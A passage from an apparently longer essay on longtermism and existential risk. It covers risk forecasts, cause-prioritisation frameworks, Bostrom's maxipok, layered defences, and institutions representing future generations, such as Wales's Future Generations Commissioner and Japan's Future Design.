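Better forecasts would reduce neglect only if people underestimate the danger. The public's first answer in FRI's survey, 5%, was close to the experts' 6% and five times the superforecasters' 1%. Coleman and colleagues' American participants also gave 5%, yet a later group still ranked most other issues above this danger. Adopting the superforecasters' estimate would give the public less reason to worry. Either people don't act on the probabilities they state, or, as the second round of FRI's survey suggests, those probabilities don't mean much.

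A government's cost-benefit analysis can depend heavily on whose forecast it uses. If the risk stays constant, the superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction by 2100 is about 0.13% per decade, and the experts' 6% is about 0.8%. In the earlier calculation, spending 1% of American GDP a year for ten years was worthwhile if it cut the risk of death by 0.085 percentage points. To do that through extinction risk alone, the spending would have to remove about two-thirds of the risk on the superforecasters' estimate, but only about a tenth on the experts'. Counting deaths in lesser catastrophes would make it easier to justify on either estimate. A measure that costs a hundredth as much could be worthwhile whichever group is right.

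Forecasts have changed what people do in other fields. Karger credits better weather forecasts with saving lives, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, where he also works, uses a forecast of retail sales in its discussions of the economy. People can check both kinds of forecast repeatedly. He thinks there is less evidence so far that pooled forecasts of political events are useful to governments, partly because officials find it hard to rely on a number from strangers without an explanation. Even a clear warning with reasons may achieve little by itself. Warnings about California's levees, for example, achieved little before Hurricane Katrina.

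Officials may not need to settle the disagreement before acting. FRI asked its forecasters how they would divide an extra $10,000 between the main risks, and both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI. One of the sceptics in the 2023 study thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of losing most of humanity was 1% or 25%. But the forecasters were dividing imaginary money that they could spend only on reducing these risks, so their answers don't show how much they would divert from schools or hospitals.

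## Methods for choosing among very large problems

A donor who knew the exact probability of every catastrophe would still have to decide where to spend her next dollar. The largest problem isn't always the best choice, because one more dollar may achieve very little there. Around 2013, Holden Karnofsky, then at a charity research project that became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, developed a way to compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours uses a quantitative version that the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt devised in 2014.

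### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

In the quantitative version, each factor is a ratio.

- Importance is the good done by solving one percentage point of the problem.
- Tractability is the share of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra dollar increases those resources.

When we multiply the three, the middle terms cancel and leave the good done per extra dollar:

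(good done / % solved) × (% solved / % more resources) × (% more resources / extra dollar)

The table compares an extra $100,000 spent on each of two imaginary problems.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Good done per percentage point solved | 100 units | 500 units |
| Current funding | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Share solved by 1% more money | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Increase in funding from $100,000 | 1% | 0.001% |
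| Share solved by $100,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Good done by $100,000 | 10 units | 0.05 units |

Problem B is five times as important as problem A, but it already has a thousand times as much money, so the donation does 200 times as much good if it goes to A. If tractability stayed the same, the two would be equally good choices once A's funding reached $2 billion.

That condition depends on a particular kind of diminishing returns. If 1% more money always solves another 0.1% of a problem, doubling the money solves about another 7%, whether funding rises from $10 million to $20 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion.

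### Where the method fails

Some projects achieve nothing until they are complete. Suppose a refuge costs $500 million and protects nobody until it is finished. If the project is $300 million short and no other donor is interested, another $100,000 is wasted. If it is $100,000 short, the same donation lets builders finish the refuge. A donor who doesn't know what others will give has to estimate the chance that her money will determine whether the project is finished.

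Returns can also increase. The first ten researchers in a new field have no textbooks and few colleagues to correct their mistakes, so the next ten may achieve more. Much of the benefit of eradicating smallpox came at the end, when countries could stop paying to protect themselves against it.

A problem may also receive little money because it is hopeless. Hardly anyone funds perpetual motion machines, so an extra dollar would increase funding by a huge percentage and still achieve nothing. The formula gives the right answer if we set tractability at zero, but someone who knows little about a problem may give it an average tractability score, and then a hopeless problem can rank first. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours' definitions give neglectedness too much weight. We can instead estimate directly how much of a problem the next dollar would solve, treating current funding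 as one clue among several.

That clue's usefulness depends on why funding is low. If governments spend little on disease surveillance because each leaves it to the others, low spending doesn't suggest that surveillance is ineffective. But low funding probably is a bad sign if many capable people have tried to solve the problem and given up.

Comparing problem A with problem B requires guessing the importance and tractability of each. Suppose each of these four guesses is typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and the errors are independent. The comparison is then typically wrong by a factor of 100. Even if A appears 200 times better than B, there is about a one in eight chance that B is better.

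More precise calculations may not help, since much of the risk may lie in the chance that the calculation is wrong. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) use safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, to show how serious this problem can be.

### Bostrom's rule and crucial considerations

Someone who can't calculate the value of every option might follow a simpler rule, such as Bostrom's "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) compares using such a rule to the way a computer plays chess. The program can't work out every game to the end, so it looks perhaps a dozen moves ahead and scores each position by things like the number of pieces left and the safety of the king. The rule "maximise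 expected value" wouldn't help, because it is as hard to tell whether an action does that as whether the action is good.

Bostrom says maxipok is a rule of thumb that will sometimes give the wrong answer. For example, it might be worth accepting a slightly higher existential risk to avoid a future of terrible suffering, which would be worse than extinction.

Even a good rule can lead people to the wrong choice if they have missed a crucial consideration, a fact or argument that would overturn their plans. Bostrom imagines a hiker who carefully works out the best direction and how much water to carry, then notices that the compass needle has come loose. He shows how such considerations can repeatedly overturn the answer to whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at a tiny scale.

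1. Fund it, because it could improve medicine and energy.
2. Don't, because people could use it to build terrible weapons.
3. Fund it, because someone will develop it anyway, and it is better if responsible people get there first.
4. Don't, because responsible people are already ahead, and more money would leave less time to prepare for the dangers.
5. Fund it, because nobody will prepare seriously until a big project begins, and a project that begins early will take longer to finish.
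6. Don't, because it would be safer to develop superintelligent AI first. AI could help control nanotechnology, but nanotechnology wouldn't help control AI.
7. Don't oppose it either, because that would alienate the scientists whose help is needed to make it safe.

We have no reason to think the seventh step is the last. Bostrom therefore recommends avoiding hasty actions that can't be reversed, doing more research, and making society better at thinking through such questions. He also suggests changing one's estimates by less than a striking new argument seems to justify, since another argument may soon support the opposite conclusion. This is sensible, but waiting is also risky, because a pandemic could start while a donor spends ten years looking for crucial considerations.

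### Broad and targeted work

Much of that advice favours improving people's ability to handle whatever happens. Beckstead (2013), in *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, contrasts this broad approach with targeted work on specific challenges that could decide humanity's future. Better schools and more honest government are examples of the broad approach, while designing a system to deflect asteroids is targeted work.

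*Broad vs. narrow interventions*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two meanings of "broad": working through a long chain of causes and working through many separate chains. Suppose better schooling prevents a catastrophe only if five steps in a row succeed, and each step has a 50% chance of working. One such chain has a 3% chance of success, but with 20 independent chains, the chance that at least one succeeds is 47%.

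People often argue that broad work has the better track record. Someone in 1800 who wanted to protect people today could not have planned for nuclear war or engineered viruses, but could have supported education or science. This is good evidence about risks that nobody can foresee, but weaker evidence about pandemics and asteroids, which we know about and can prepare for directly.

Broad work may also include preventing smaller disasters. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, finds it unclear whether nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could kill everyone. It argues that a civilisation that avoids these disasters or copes well with them would be better prepared for a threat that could kill everyone. But broad progress gives people more power to cause harm as well as prevent it. Bostrom couldn't tell whether faster economic growth would make existential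 catastrophe more or less likely.

### Three layers of defence

Once someone has chosen a risk to work on, they have to decide at what stage to try to stop it. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of protection.

| Layer | Purpose | Engineered pandemic | Large asteroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Stop the catastrophe from starting | Restrict dangerous information | Find and deflect it |
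| Response | Stop it from becoming global | Detect and contain the outbreak early | Almost nothing |
| Resilience | Keep some people alive and able to recover | Build self-sufficient refuges | Secure food production |

A risk causes extinction only if it gets through every layer. If c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g the chance that it then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe then causes extinction, the probability of extinction is

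p = c × g × e

Suppose c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 1%. Then p is 1 in 5,000, and halving any one of them reduces p to 1 in 10,000. Lowering c by half a percentage point reduces p by only 5%, while lowering e by the same amount halves it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that we should compare layers by how many times we can halve the chance of a risk getting through, rather than by percentage points.

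This is why it is usually best to spread a large budget across the layers. Suppose that in each layer the first halving of risk costs $1 billion, the second $2 billion and the third $4 billion. A government with $7 billion could spend it all on prevention and cut the risk to an eighth of its original level. Or it could pay for the first halving in all three layers and the second in two of them, and cut the risk to 1/32. A government with only $1 billion can afford one halving, so it should choose a single layer.

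The model doesn't show how to divide money between different risks. The layers can also interfere with each other. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that restricting traffic during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment. Strong defences in one layer can also make people careless about another, much as people may build on a flood plain because a levee protects it.

Resilience has trade-offs of its own. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which places would best withstand global catastrophes, finds that nowhere is safe from all of them. Australia does well against the widest range, but it still depends on trade and international cooperation. Isolation helps a country keep out disease but makes it harder to import what it can't produce.

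Some events weaken every layer of defence against extinction without threatening extinction themselves. A regional war, for example, could make countries less willing to cooperate on anything. The deadliest accident in aviation history had a similarly indirect cause. After a terrorist attack at one airport, planes were diverted to another, where they blocked the usual separate routes for taxiing and take-off, and two planes collided on the runway.

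### Developing safeguards first

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow technologies that increase existential risk and speed up those that reduce it. A broader version, often called differential progress, also aims to make wisdom and international cooperation grow faster than dangerous capabilities. Bostrom believes that unless civilisation collapses, people will eventually develop every generally useful technology. If so, they can't avoid the dangerous ones, but they may be able to choose which technologies come first.

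Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 20 years and a safeguard against it in 25. If each year with the technology but without the safeguard carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is about 5%. Developing the safeguard three years sooner lowers it to about 2%. Speeding up all science by a quarter would bring the technology in 16 years and the safeguard in 20, which lowers the risk only to about 4%. But if the safeguard is a treaty that will take 25 years to negotiate regardless of scientific progress, faster science widens the gap to nine years and raises the risk to nearly 9%.

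It is often hard to tell which technologies to speed up. In 2014 Bostrom guessed that faster progress in computer hardware would be bad, because it would leave less time to prepare for advanced AI and let people build it with less understanding. But he added that someone who expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity soon might want AI as early as possible. If he was right about hardware, an administrator who helps a computer science department run more smoothly might be making the world slightly worse. An argument that implies this is probably too uncertain to guide everyday decisions, though it may still help decide which large research programmes to fund.

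The same research can produce both a danger and its safeguard, as work on pathogens does. If only one country slows its research, a less careful rival may take the lead. Bostrom thought a small group could do little to slow a whole field, and might achieve more by befriending its scientists and encouraging them to add safeguards.

### From extinction to other lasting harms

Longtermists have recently debated whether avoiding existential catastrophe should be their main goal. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi argue against maxipok with a hypothetical case in which terrorists have a 1% chance of causing human extinction this century with biological weapons. A strong world government would remove that risk, but its authoritarian control would permanently make the future 5% less valuable.

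If the future would otherwise be worth 100 units, its expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. The government is still the better choice under maxipok, which ranks options only by their chance of avoiding catastrophe.

The rule would work if nearly every possible future were either almost worthless or close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi consider several reasons to expect this, such as the idea that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually discover what is right and act on it. They object that a dictator might understand morality and not care, and that groups with different values might divide up space between them. The future could then have almost any value between these extremes.

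They think events this century could permanently affect that value. For example, advanced AI might enforce a constitution forever by copying itself and checking that its goals hadn't changed. They propose that longtermists work on any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, including what rights to give digital minds. *How to make the future better* suggests delaying large-scale space settlement, partly to stop one country or company from using the solar system's resources to dominate everyone else.

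This would bring longtermism closer to the expansive form that Greaves and Tarsney describe, in which there are many ways to improve the far future. But a commenter on the forum post *Against Maxipok* replies that most such permanent changes would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been. On the commenter's view, they would therefore count as existential catastrophes, which maxipok already implies we should prevent. The commenter objects less to the paper than to the forum post, because the paper is clear that it criticises its own, more precise version of Bostrom's rule. Bostrom had said that smaller permanent changes could be exceptions to the rule.

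*Better Futures*, an essay series from MacAskill's research organisation, Forethought, treats the expected value of the future as the chance that we survive multiplied by how good the future would be if we did. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill (2025) expects that even if we survive, the future will probably be only a small fraction as good as it could be. If the chance of survival were 80% and the future would then be 10% as good as possible, its expected value would be 8% of the maximum. Guaranteeing survival would raise that only to 10%, while making the future 50% as good as possible if we survive would raise it to 40%.

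That shows how much there is to gain, but not how easy the gains are to achieve. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 80.8% is worth as much as raising the quality of the future from 10% to 10.1%, and nobody knows which would be easier. A contributor to the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* argues that preventing disasters is less neglected, because people already want protection from them and will probably pay for more as the risks become obvious, while few people have any interest in other ways of improving the far future.

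Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, thinks the shift has already begun, and that longtermists now give more attention to the danger that a few people will use AI to seize extreme power. She gives several possible reasons: AI systems understand human goals better than many people expected; AI is improving slowly enough for people to plan to seize control of it, but perhaps too fast for governments to adapt; and American political institutions have weakened. She also suspects that the news and the wish to find allies may have influenced longtermists, since more people worry about tyranny than about extinction.

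Hutchinson's main doubt is how long the effects will last. Extinction is clearly permanent, whereas the effects of most attempts to change society have faded within years or centuries. Dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died, though AI might remove that limit. Ord likewise calls existential catastrophes a clear example of how present actions can have lasting effects, because they could happen in our time, people could prevent them, and humanity could not recover from them.

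A commenter on Hutchinson's post replies that preventing extinction changes the distant future only if the risk later falls to a very low level, which is the assumption Thorstad questions. If settling space makes humanity safe, it might also preserve the values and governments that settlers take with them. MacAskill replies that an AI takeover would probably not end civilisation, because the AI systems would go on to settle space. He personally estimates a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 will stop life from Earth ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance of an event that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation, though he thinks one with predictable effects is less likely.

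Longtermists don't always have to choose between problems, because some measures address more than one. Hutchinson notes that protecting whistleblowers at AI companies could expose both unsafe systems and plans to seize power. They do have to choose in other cases, such as when deciding whether to spend a career preventing engineered pandemics or protecting democracy.

### Who should make these judgements

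MacAskill surveyed 16 people at a meeting on existential security in February 2026. They ranked concentration of power through AI as the top priority, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth. He warned that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative. The survey also illustrates an older complaint that too few people set the field's priorities.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the most influential approach to existential risk relies on contestable assumptions, including longtermist ethics and the belief that advanced technology could bring about a wonderful future, and that few people share this outlook. They worry that someone who believes humanity's whole future is at stake may support dangerous measures to protect it. They recommend separating the study of how extinction could happen from the question of what future would be best,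 bringing in a wider range of researchers, and opening the field's policy recommendations to democratic scrutiny.

Similar complaints predate the term "longtermism". *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objected that those in charge of experimental facilities chose which scientists to consult about catastrophic risk, and that those scientists applied their own standards of what was acceptable.

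The forecasting tournament gives some support to Cremer and Kemp's concern. The experts were much more likely than the superforecasters to have links to effective altruism, and they gave much higher estimates of the risk. Like-minded people may share errors that they won't correct by talking among themselves, though the experts' estimates weren't necessarily wrong.

A longtermist can rightly object that voting can't settle how likely a pandemic is, but citizens can reasonably decide how much risk to accept and what to give up to reduce it. Opinion polls would be a poor way to find out what they think, because the public's estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on how researchers ask. People would need time and information to form a considered view.

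Longtermists can also point out that some of their proposals don't depend on the disputed assumptions. Shulman and Thornley's case for preventing catastrophes uses ordinary cost-benefit analysis and can succeed even if we count only living Americans. This is a good answer for pandemic surveillance, but not for refuges or for the world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example. Citizens who voted for that government would give up some of their own freedom to be safer, and would also make that choice for everyone born after them, who would have no vote.

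## Institutions that represent future people

People who are not yet born cannot vote on decisions that will affect them. Even a minister who reasons well, reads good forecasts and knows which problems matter most has to please living voters, who rarely reward prevention. Some reformers therefore want to change who takes part in decisions and what politicians gain from them. For example, a parliament could appoint an official to speak for future people, or pay its members years later according to how well their decisions turned out. Several governments have tried appointing such officials, but delayed pay is still only a proposal.

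### Wales's commissioner

Wales passed its Well-being of Future Generations Act in 2015. *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* (Minnis, 2026), a briefing for the Welsh parliament, explains that the Act now applies to 55 public bodies, including councils, health boards and the Welsh ministers. Each must set objectives that serve seven national goals, such as a healthier Wales and a more equal one, and consider long-term effects and ways of preventing problems. Ministers appoint a Future Generations Commissioner for seven years to act as a guardian of future people's interests.

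The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales can give advice, publish research and recommend changes. The commissioner's strongest power is a formal review, in which a public body has to supply evidence and respond to the recommendations. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, carried out two reviews, one on how public bodies buy goods and services and one on the Welsh Government. Her successor, Derek Walker, who took over in 2023, said in February 2026 that he would announce the next review after that May's election.

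According to Minnis, public bodies must take all reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations. But Walker told the Senedd's Equality and Social Justice Committee that these bodies don't have to carry out a review's recommendations, and he described his role as the weakest type of commissioner in Wales. The committee's report, *Fit for the Future?* (2026), also quotes an economist who compared the office's £1.6 million a year with a Welsh public sector of almost £30 billion, or about £1 for every £19,000. Reviews cost extra, and new accounting rules prevent Walker from saving up for them, so he depends on money from the ministers he may want to investigate.

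The office has had some influence. In its written answer to the Senedd, *WQ98173 (e)* (2026), the Welsh Government called the commissioner a leading factor behind a 2023 duty on socially responsible procurement. The government appoints and funds the commissioner, so it isn't an impartial judge. In 2019 the Welsh first minister cancelled a motorway near Newport that Howe had opposed and that would have cost more than £1 billion. He gave the cost as one of his reasons, so he might have cancelled it without her opposition.

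Walker failed to persuade the Welsh government to reserve money for prevention and increase the amount over time. The government argued that public bodies should control their own budgets and that preventive spending is hard to separate from other spending. The Act, however, was meant to stop immediate needs from taking priority over prevention.

The Auditor General for Wales concluded in 2025 that the Act "is not driving the system-wide change that was intended", though he also found good examples. Nobody has successfully used it to challenge a public body's decision in court. Campaigners against fast-food outlets, for instance, tried to use it in planning disputes and lost. The Welsh Government says it chose not to give people enforceable rights, because it wanted to encourage better decisions rather than punish bad ones.

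### Finland, Israel and Hungary

Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993. Its 17 members are ordinary MPs. Once each parliamentary term, the government publishes a report on the country's long-term future, and the committee prepares parliament's reply. Ministers therefore have to explain their long-term thinking to politicians from every major party. But the committee rarely handles bills, so it is hard to name a law it changed or stopped.

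Israel created a stronger office in 2001, with a commissioner who could delay legislation. Parliament left the post empty after a single term and ultimately abolished it. Two academics who gave evidence to the Senedd committee said that such powers led to the abolition.

Hungary's parliament elected a commissioner for future generations in 2008, with powers to investigate complaints about the environment and take part in court cases. In 2012 the country reorganised its ombudsmen and replaced him with a deputy inside a general human rights office. But the new constitution included a duty to preserve natural resources for future generations. In 2018, after the president asked for a ruling, the Constitutional Court relied on this duty to strike down a law that would have let people dig wells without a permit. So a court and a written duty can sometimes protect future people without a strong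 commissioner.

| Body | Main power | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Wales's commissioner | Review public bodies and recommend changes | Still operating |
| Finland's committee | Reply to the government's report on the future | Still operating |
| Israel's commissioner | Delay legislation | Abolished after one term |
| Hungary's commissioner | Investigate complaints and join court cases | Replaced by a deputy |
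| UN special envoy | Argue for long-term thinking | Nobody appointed |

### The United Nations declaration

In September 2024, world leaders adopted a Declaration on Future Generations at a UN summit in New York. They took note of the Secretary-General's plan to appoint a special envoy for future generations, an idea that United Nations University traces to the Brundtland Commission's 1987 report. They also agreed to meet in 2028 to review their progress.

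Two weeks later, a senior UN official said that the appointment would come within weeks. But in June 2025 the UN's budget committee declined to fund the post, according to *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026). The member states sit on that committee, so the declaration failed its first test with the same governments that had promised to consider future people. The UN's official progress page, *Paragraph 32(a)*, lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the organisation's finances and reforms.

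Some less visible work has continued. The UN planned to have a network of staff responsible for future generations across its agencies by June 2026, and its *Paragraph 31* lists the network as in progress. Tilbury, a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar, thinks some of this work may prove as important as appointing an envoy.

She also contrasts the UN with the European Commission, which adopted a strategy on fairness between generations in March 2026. The strategy builds checks on how major proposals affect young people into the EU's normal lawmaking procedure. The Commission also promises an index of inequality between generations and a progress report in early 2028. Much of the strategy concerns housing, jobs, education and inherited wealth, so it would mainly benefit people already alive.

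### Asking people to speak for the future

The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo wanted to find out whether ordinary people would make different decisions if someone in the room represented future generations. According to the Kyoto University of Advanced Science's *Future Design Research Center (FDRC)*, the idea began in 2012, when Saijo presented a method for solving social dilemmas and someone at dinner afterwards pointed out that it left out people in the future. Another guest told him that the Iroquois consider important decisions from the viewpoint of people seven generations ahead. Saijo called his approach Future Design.

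Saijo and his colleagues tested it with a game in which groups of three play one after another, each group standing for a generation. In a typical version, the first group can take $36 or $27 to share. If it takes the larger sum, both amounts fall by $9 for the next group, which then chooses between $27 and $18. If it takes the smaller sum, the next group gets the same choice. Five groups that always take the larger sum receive $36, $27, $18, $9 and nothing, a total of $90. If they always take the smaller sum, they receive $27 each, a total of $135.

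In some groups, the researchers asked one of the three players to negotiate on behalf of future generations. *Negotiating with the Future* reports that 60% of groups chose the sustainable option when a player had this role, compared with 28% when nobody did. To explain the effect, Saijo argues in the Intergenerational Foundation's *Designing the world with future generations in mind* (2022) that people can feel happier for giving something up if it helps future generations, but that modern institutions suppress this ability.

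A simpler explanation is that a player assigned to argue for future generations will probably do so, and the other two may give way to avoid a quarrel over $9. It is much harder to persuade a town to close a hospital ward or a country to raise taxes. The later groups also receive their money soon and can spend it as they like, so nobody has to guess what they want.

Saijo and his colleagues have also tried the method on real plans. In *Future Design Research*, Kobayashi describes how in 2015 the researchers helped Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, plan for the years up to 2060. Some residents represented people living in 2060, others represented the present, and the two groups then negotiated. More than half of the measures they agreed on came from the residents representing the future.

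Yahaba is better evidence than the game because residents were discussing their own town. But agreeing on a plan is much easier than carrying it out, and it will take decades to learn whether these measures made Yahaba a better place to live.

### Paying decision-makers later

Giving younger people more political power may seem a natural way to represent the future, since they will live to see more of it. But the philosopher Tyler John, in *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?*, reports that researchers have found no link between people's age and their support for long-term policies. He proposes citizens' assemblies of young people, with a system of rewards that he calls retrospective accountability. In a more general version of the proposal, the members can be any age. It could work like this:

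1. In 2030 a lottery chooses an assembly of citizens, who study the issues and make decisions.
2. In 2050 a new assembly judges how well those decisions have served future generations and sets a payment for each former member.
3. In 2070 a third assembly decides what to pay the members from 2050. It considers both their policies and how fairly they judged the 2030 assembly.
4. Each later assembly does the same for the one before it.

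The third step extends the incentive beyond 2050. Suppose the 2030 assembly borrows heavily to make everyone rich in 2050 and leaves the debt to people in 2070. The 2050 assembly might want to pay its predecessors well. But the 2070 assembly will have to repay the debt, and it can punish the 2050 members for rewarding such a bad decision by cutting their payments. The 2070 assembly also has to worry about what people in 2090 will think, and so on.

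The system depends on everyone expecting it to last. If a government has a 10% chance of scrapping it in each 20-year period, the system has a 59% chance of surviving for a century and about a 0.5% chance of surviving for a thousand years. Members would therefore have some reason to think about their great-grandchildren, but very little reason to think about people living a thousand years from now.

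Luck is another problem, particularly with rare disasters. Even over 20 years, the chance of a severe pandemic is 15% if an assembly adopts the measures in the earlier example and 18% if it does nothing, so assessors who looked only at what happened would often reward the wrong people. To avoid this, they would have to judge whether a decision was sensible given what its makers knew, which requires the same disputed estimates that make these risks hard to deal with now. Withholding payments also couldn't penalise decisions that led to human extinction, because nobody would be left to withhold them.

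### Research, assessments and a chamber for the future

John and MacAskill proposed a wider set of changes in 2021. *Longtermist Institutional Reform* recommends four:

- research institutes and archivists within government, to study long-term trends and keep useful records
- posterity impact assessments, which would describe a proposed law's likely effects on future generations
- futures assemblies, made up of randomly chosen citizens
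- a separate house of parliament to represent future generations

The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* lists five reforms that need more study. One is to link the pensions of politicians and public servants to their country's later performance. Such a pension would give a 50-year-old minister a reason to care about the next 30 years or so, but one person can do little to change a national average. Ministers might also manipulate whichever measure decided their pensions.

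Research institutes would be the easiest of the four to create, because they take no power from anyone. They would help a government that wants to plan ahead but lacks information, but would do little for one that benefits from ignoring the information it has.

An impact assessment makes it harder for a government to say that it never considered the future. But opponents of new buildings and railways have often used environmental assessments to delay construction on weak grounds, and effects on people in 2300 are much harder to check than effects on a river. Having an independent institute write the assessments could make them less political, but the institute would still have to admit that it has little idea what effects most laws will have after a century.

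### What future people would want

Future people can't complain if their representative misunderstands their needs, as disabled people can about a commissioner who represents them. If a commissioner for future people opposes nuclear power, nobody alive can tell whether future people would object to the waste or be grateful for the cleaner air nuclear power would bring. The commissioner may present their own opinions as those of future people.

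This matters less for some decisions than for others. Future people will almost certainly need safe water and want to avoid plagues and a ruined civilisation. A representative who dealt only with such matters would rarely have to guess what they want. But the Welsh Act also covers culture and language, and people born two centuries from now may have very different views on these from anyone alive today.

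### Strong bodies, weak bodies and democracy

Finland's committee and Wales's commissioner have little power and have survived, while Israel's commissioner had more and lasted for one term. Governments may tend to ignore weak bodies and abolish strong ones, but there are too few cases to be sure, and Hungary changed its entire constitution at about the same time as it downgraded its commissioner. Still, a parliament that creates such an office can usually abolish it, and has most reason to do so when the office obstructs its plans.

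A government can also keep the office but control it. The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* lets ministers dismiss a commissioner they consider unfit, unable or unwilling to do the job. The Senedd committee wants the next Welsh Government to consider letting parliament appoint and fund the commissioner instead, and letting the commissioner take public bodies to court. The committee rejected much tougher powers because it feared they would damage the commissioner's cooperation with public bodies. This seems a reasonable compromise, though a government that loses in court may start to see the office as Israel's parliament saw its own commission for future generations.

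A more basic objection to a house of parliament with a veto is that it could block money for hospitals in order to build refuges, and the people it claimed to represent could never vote it out. Supporters can reply that democracies already let courts overrule elected politicians to protect people who would otherwise lose every vote. But courts usually apply a text that living citizens can amend, while this house would have to decide what future people want. Many people tell researchers they want more legal protection for future generations, but they might not want a chamber that could overrule them.

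In a collection edited by Greaves and colleagues, the philosophers Andreas Schmidt and Jacob Barrett (2025) ask whether giving great weight to the long run conflicts with justice, equality, freedom, legitimacy and democracy. They argue that the conflicts are less clear than they appear, and that some of these values may support protecting future people. They also think the case for longtermism may be stronger for institutions than for individual actions, because institutions affect so many people for so long. But bad institutions can last as long as good ones, so the argument is useful only if we can tell in advance which are which.

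The least controversial powers make a government explain itself without stopping it from acting. For example, Parliament could require ministers to answer a commissioner's report in public within six months. Voters would still have the final say, and they would know what they were choosing.

### Decades rather than millennia

Longtermists ask what will happen over thousands or millions of years, but existing institutions plan for much shorter periods. The Senedd committee heard that some Welsh public bodies set objectives for more than a decade, and others for five years or less. Yahaba's plan covered 45 years. None of the seven Welsh goals is specifically about preventing a catastrophe that could end civilisation.

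These bodies could still help protect the long-run future. If Shulman and Thornley are right, concern for people alive today is enough to justify most of the measures that would reduce existential risk. A commissioner who thought only 30 years ahead could therefore do a great deal of good by pressing for better pandemic surveillance. But an office with £1.6 million a year and responsibility for everything from river pollution to the arts is unlikely to take on that task unless someone assigns it.

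### Influence and results

Some evidence suggests that these institutions change what governments discuss and how they make decisions. The Auditor General found that the Welsh Act had affected long-term planning and daily working practices in some public bodies, although Audit Wales singled out the health system as needing more progress. Several witnesses told the Senedd committee that it is hard to show that the Act caused any particular decision.

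Evidence that people are better off as a result is much weaker. The Auditor General said it would be difficult, if not impossible, to judge whether the Act offers value for money. The minister responsible for the Act said she was proud of it but not content with its outcomes or with progress on the national indicators. Even a sharp improvement in those indicators would be hard to attribute to the Act, because it began shortly before Brexit and Covid-19.

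Researchers could learn more by comparing similar places with and without a reform. Wales extended the Act to eight more public bodies in 2024, so researchers could check whether those bodies began to spend more on prevention than similar ones elsewhere in Britain. A lottery among Japanese towns would allow an even better comparison. If 40 towns wanted to try Future Design, the lottery could choose 20 to start at once and 20 to wait five years. Researchers could then compare how much each group spent on maintaining water pipes, strengthening buildings against earthquakes and other work whose benefits come later. They would learn whether giving future people a voice had changed the towns' spending as well as their plans, but not whether people in 2300 were better off.
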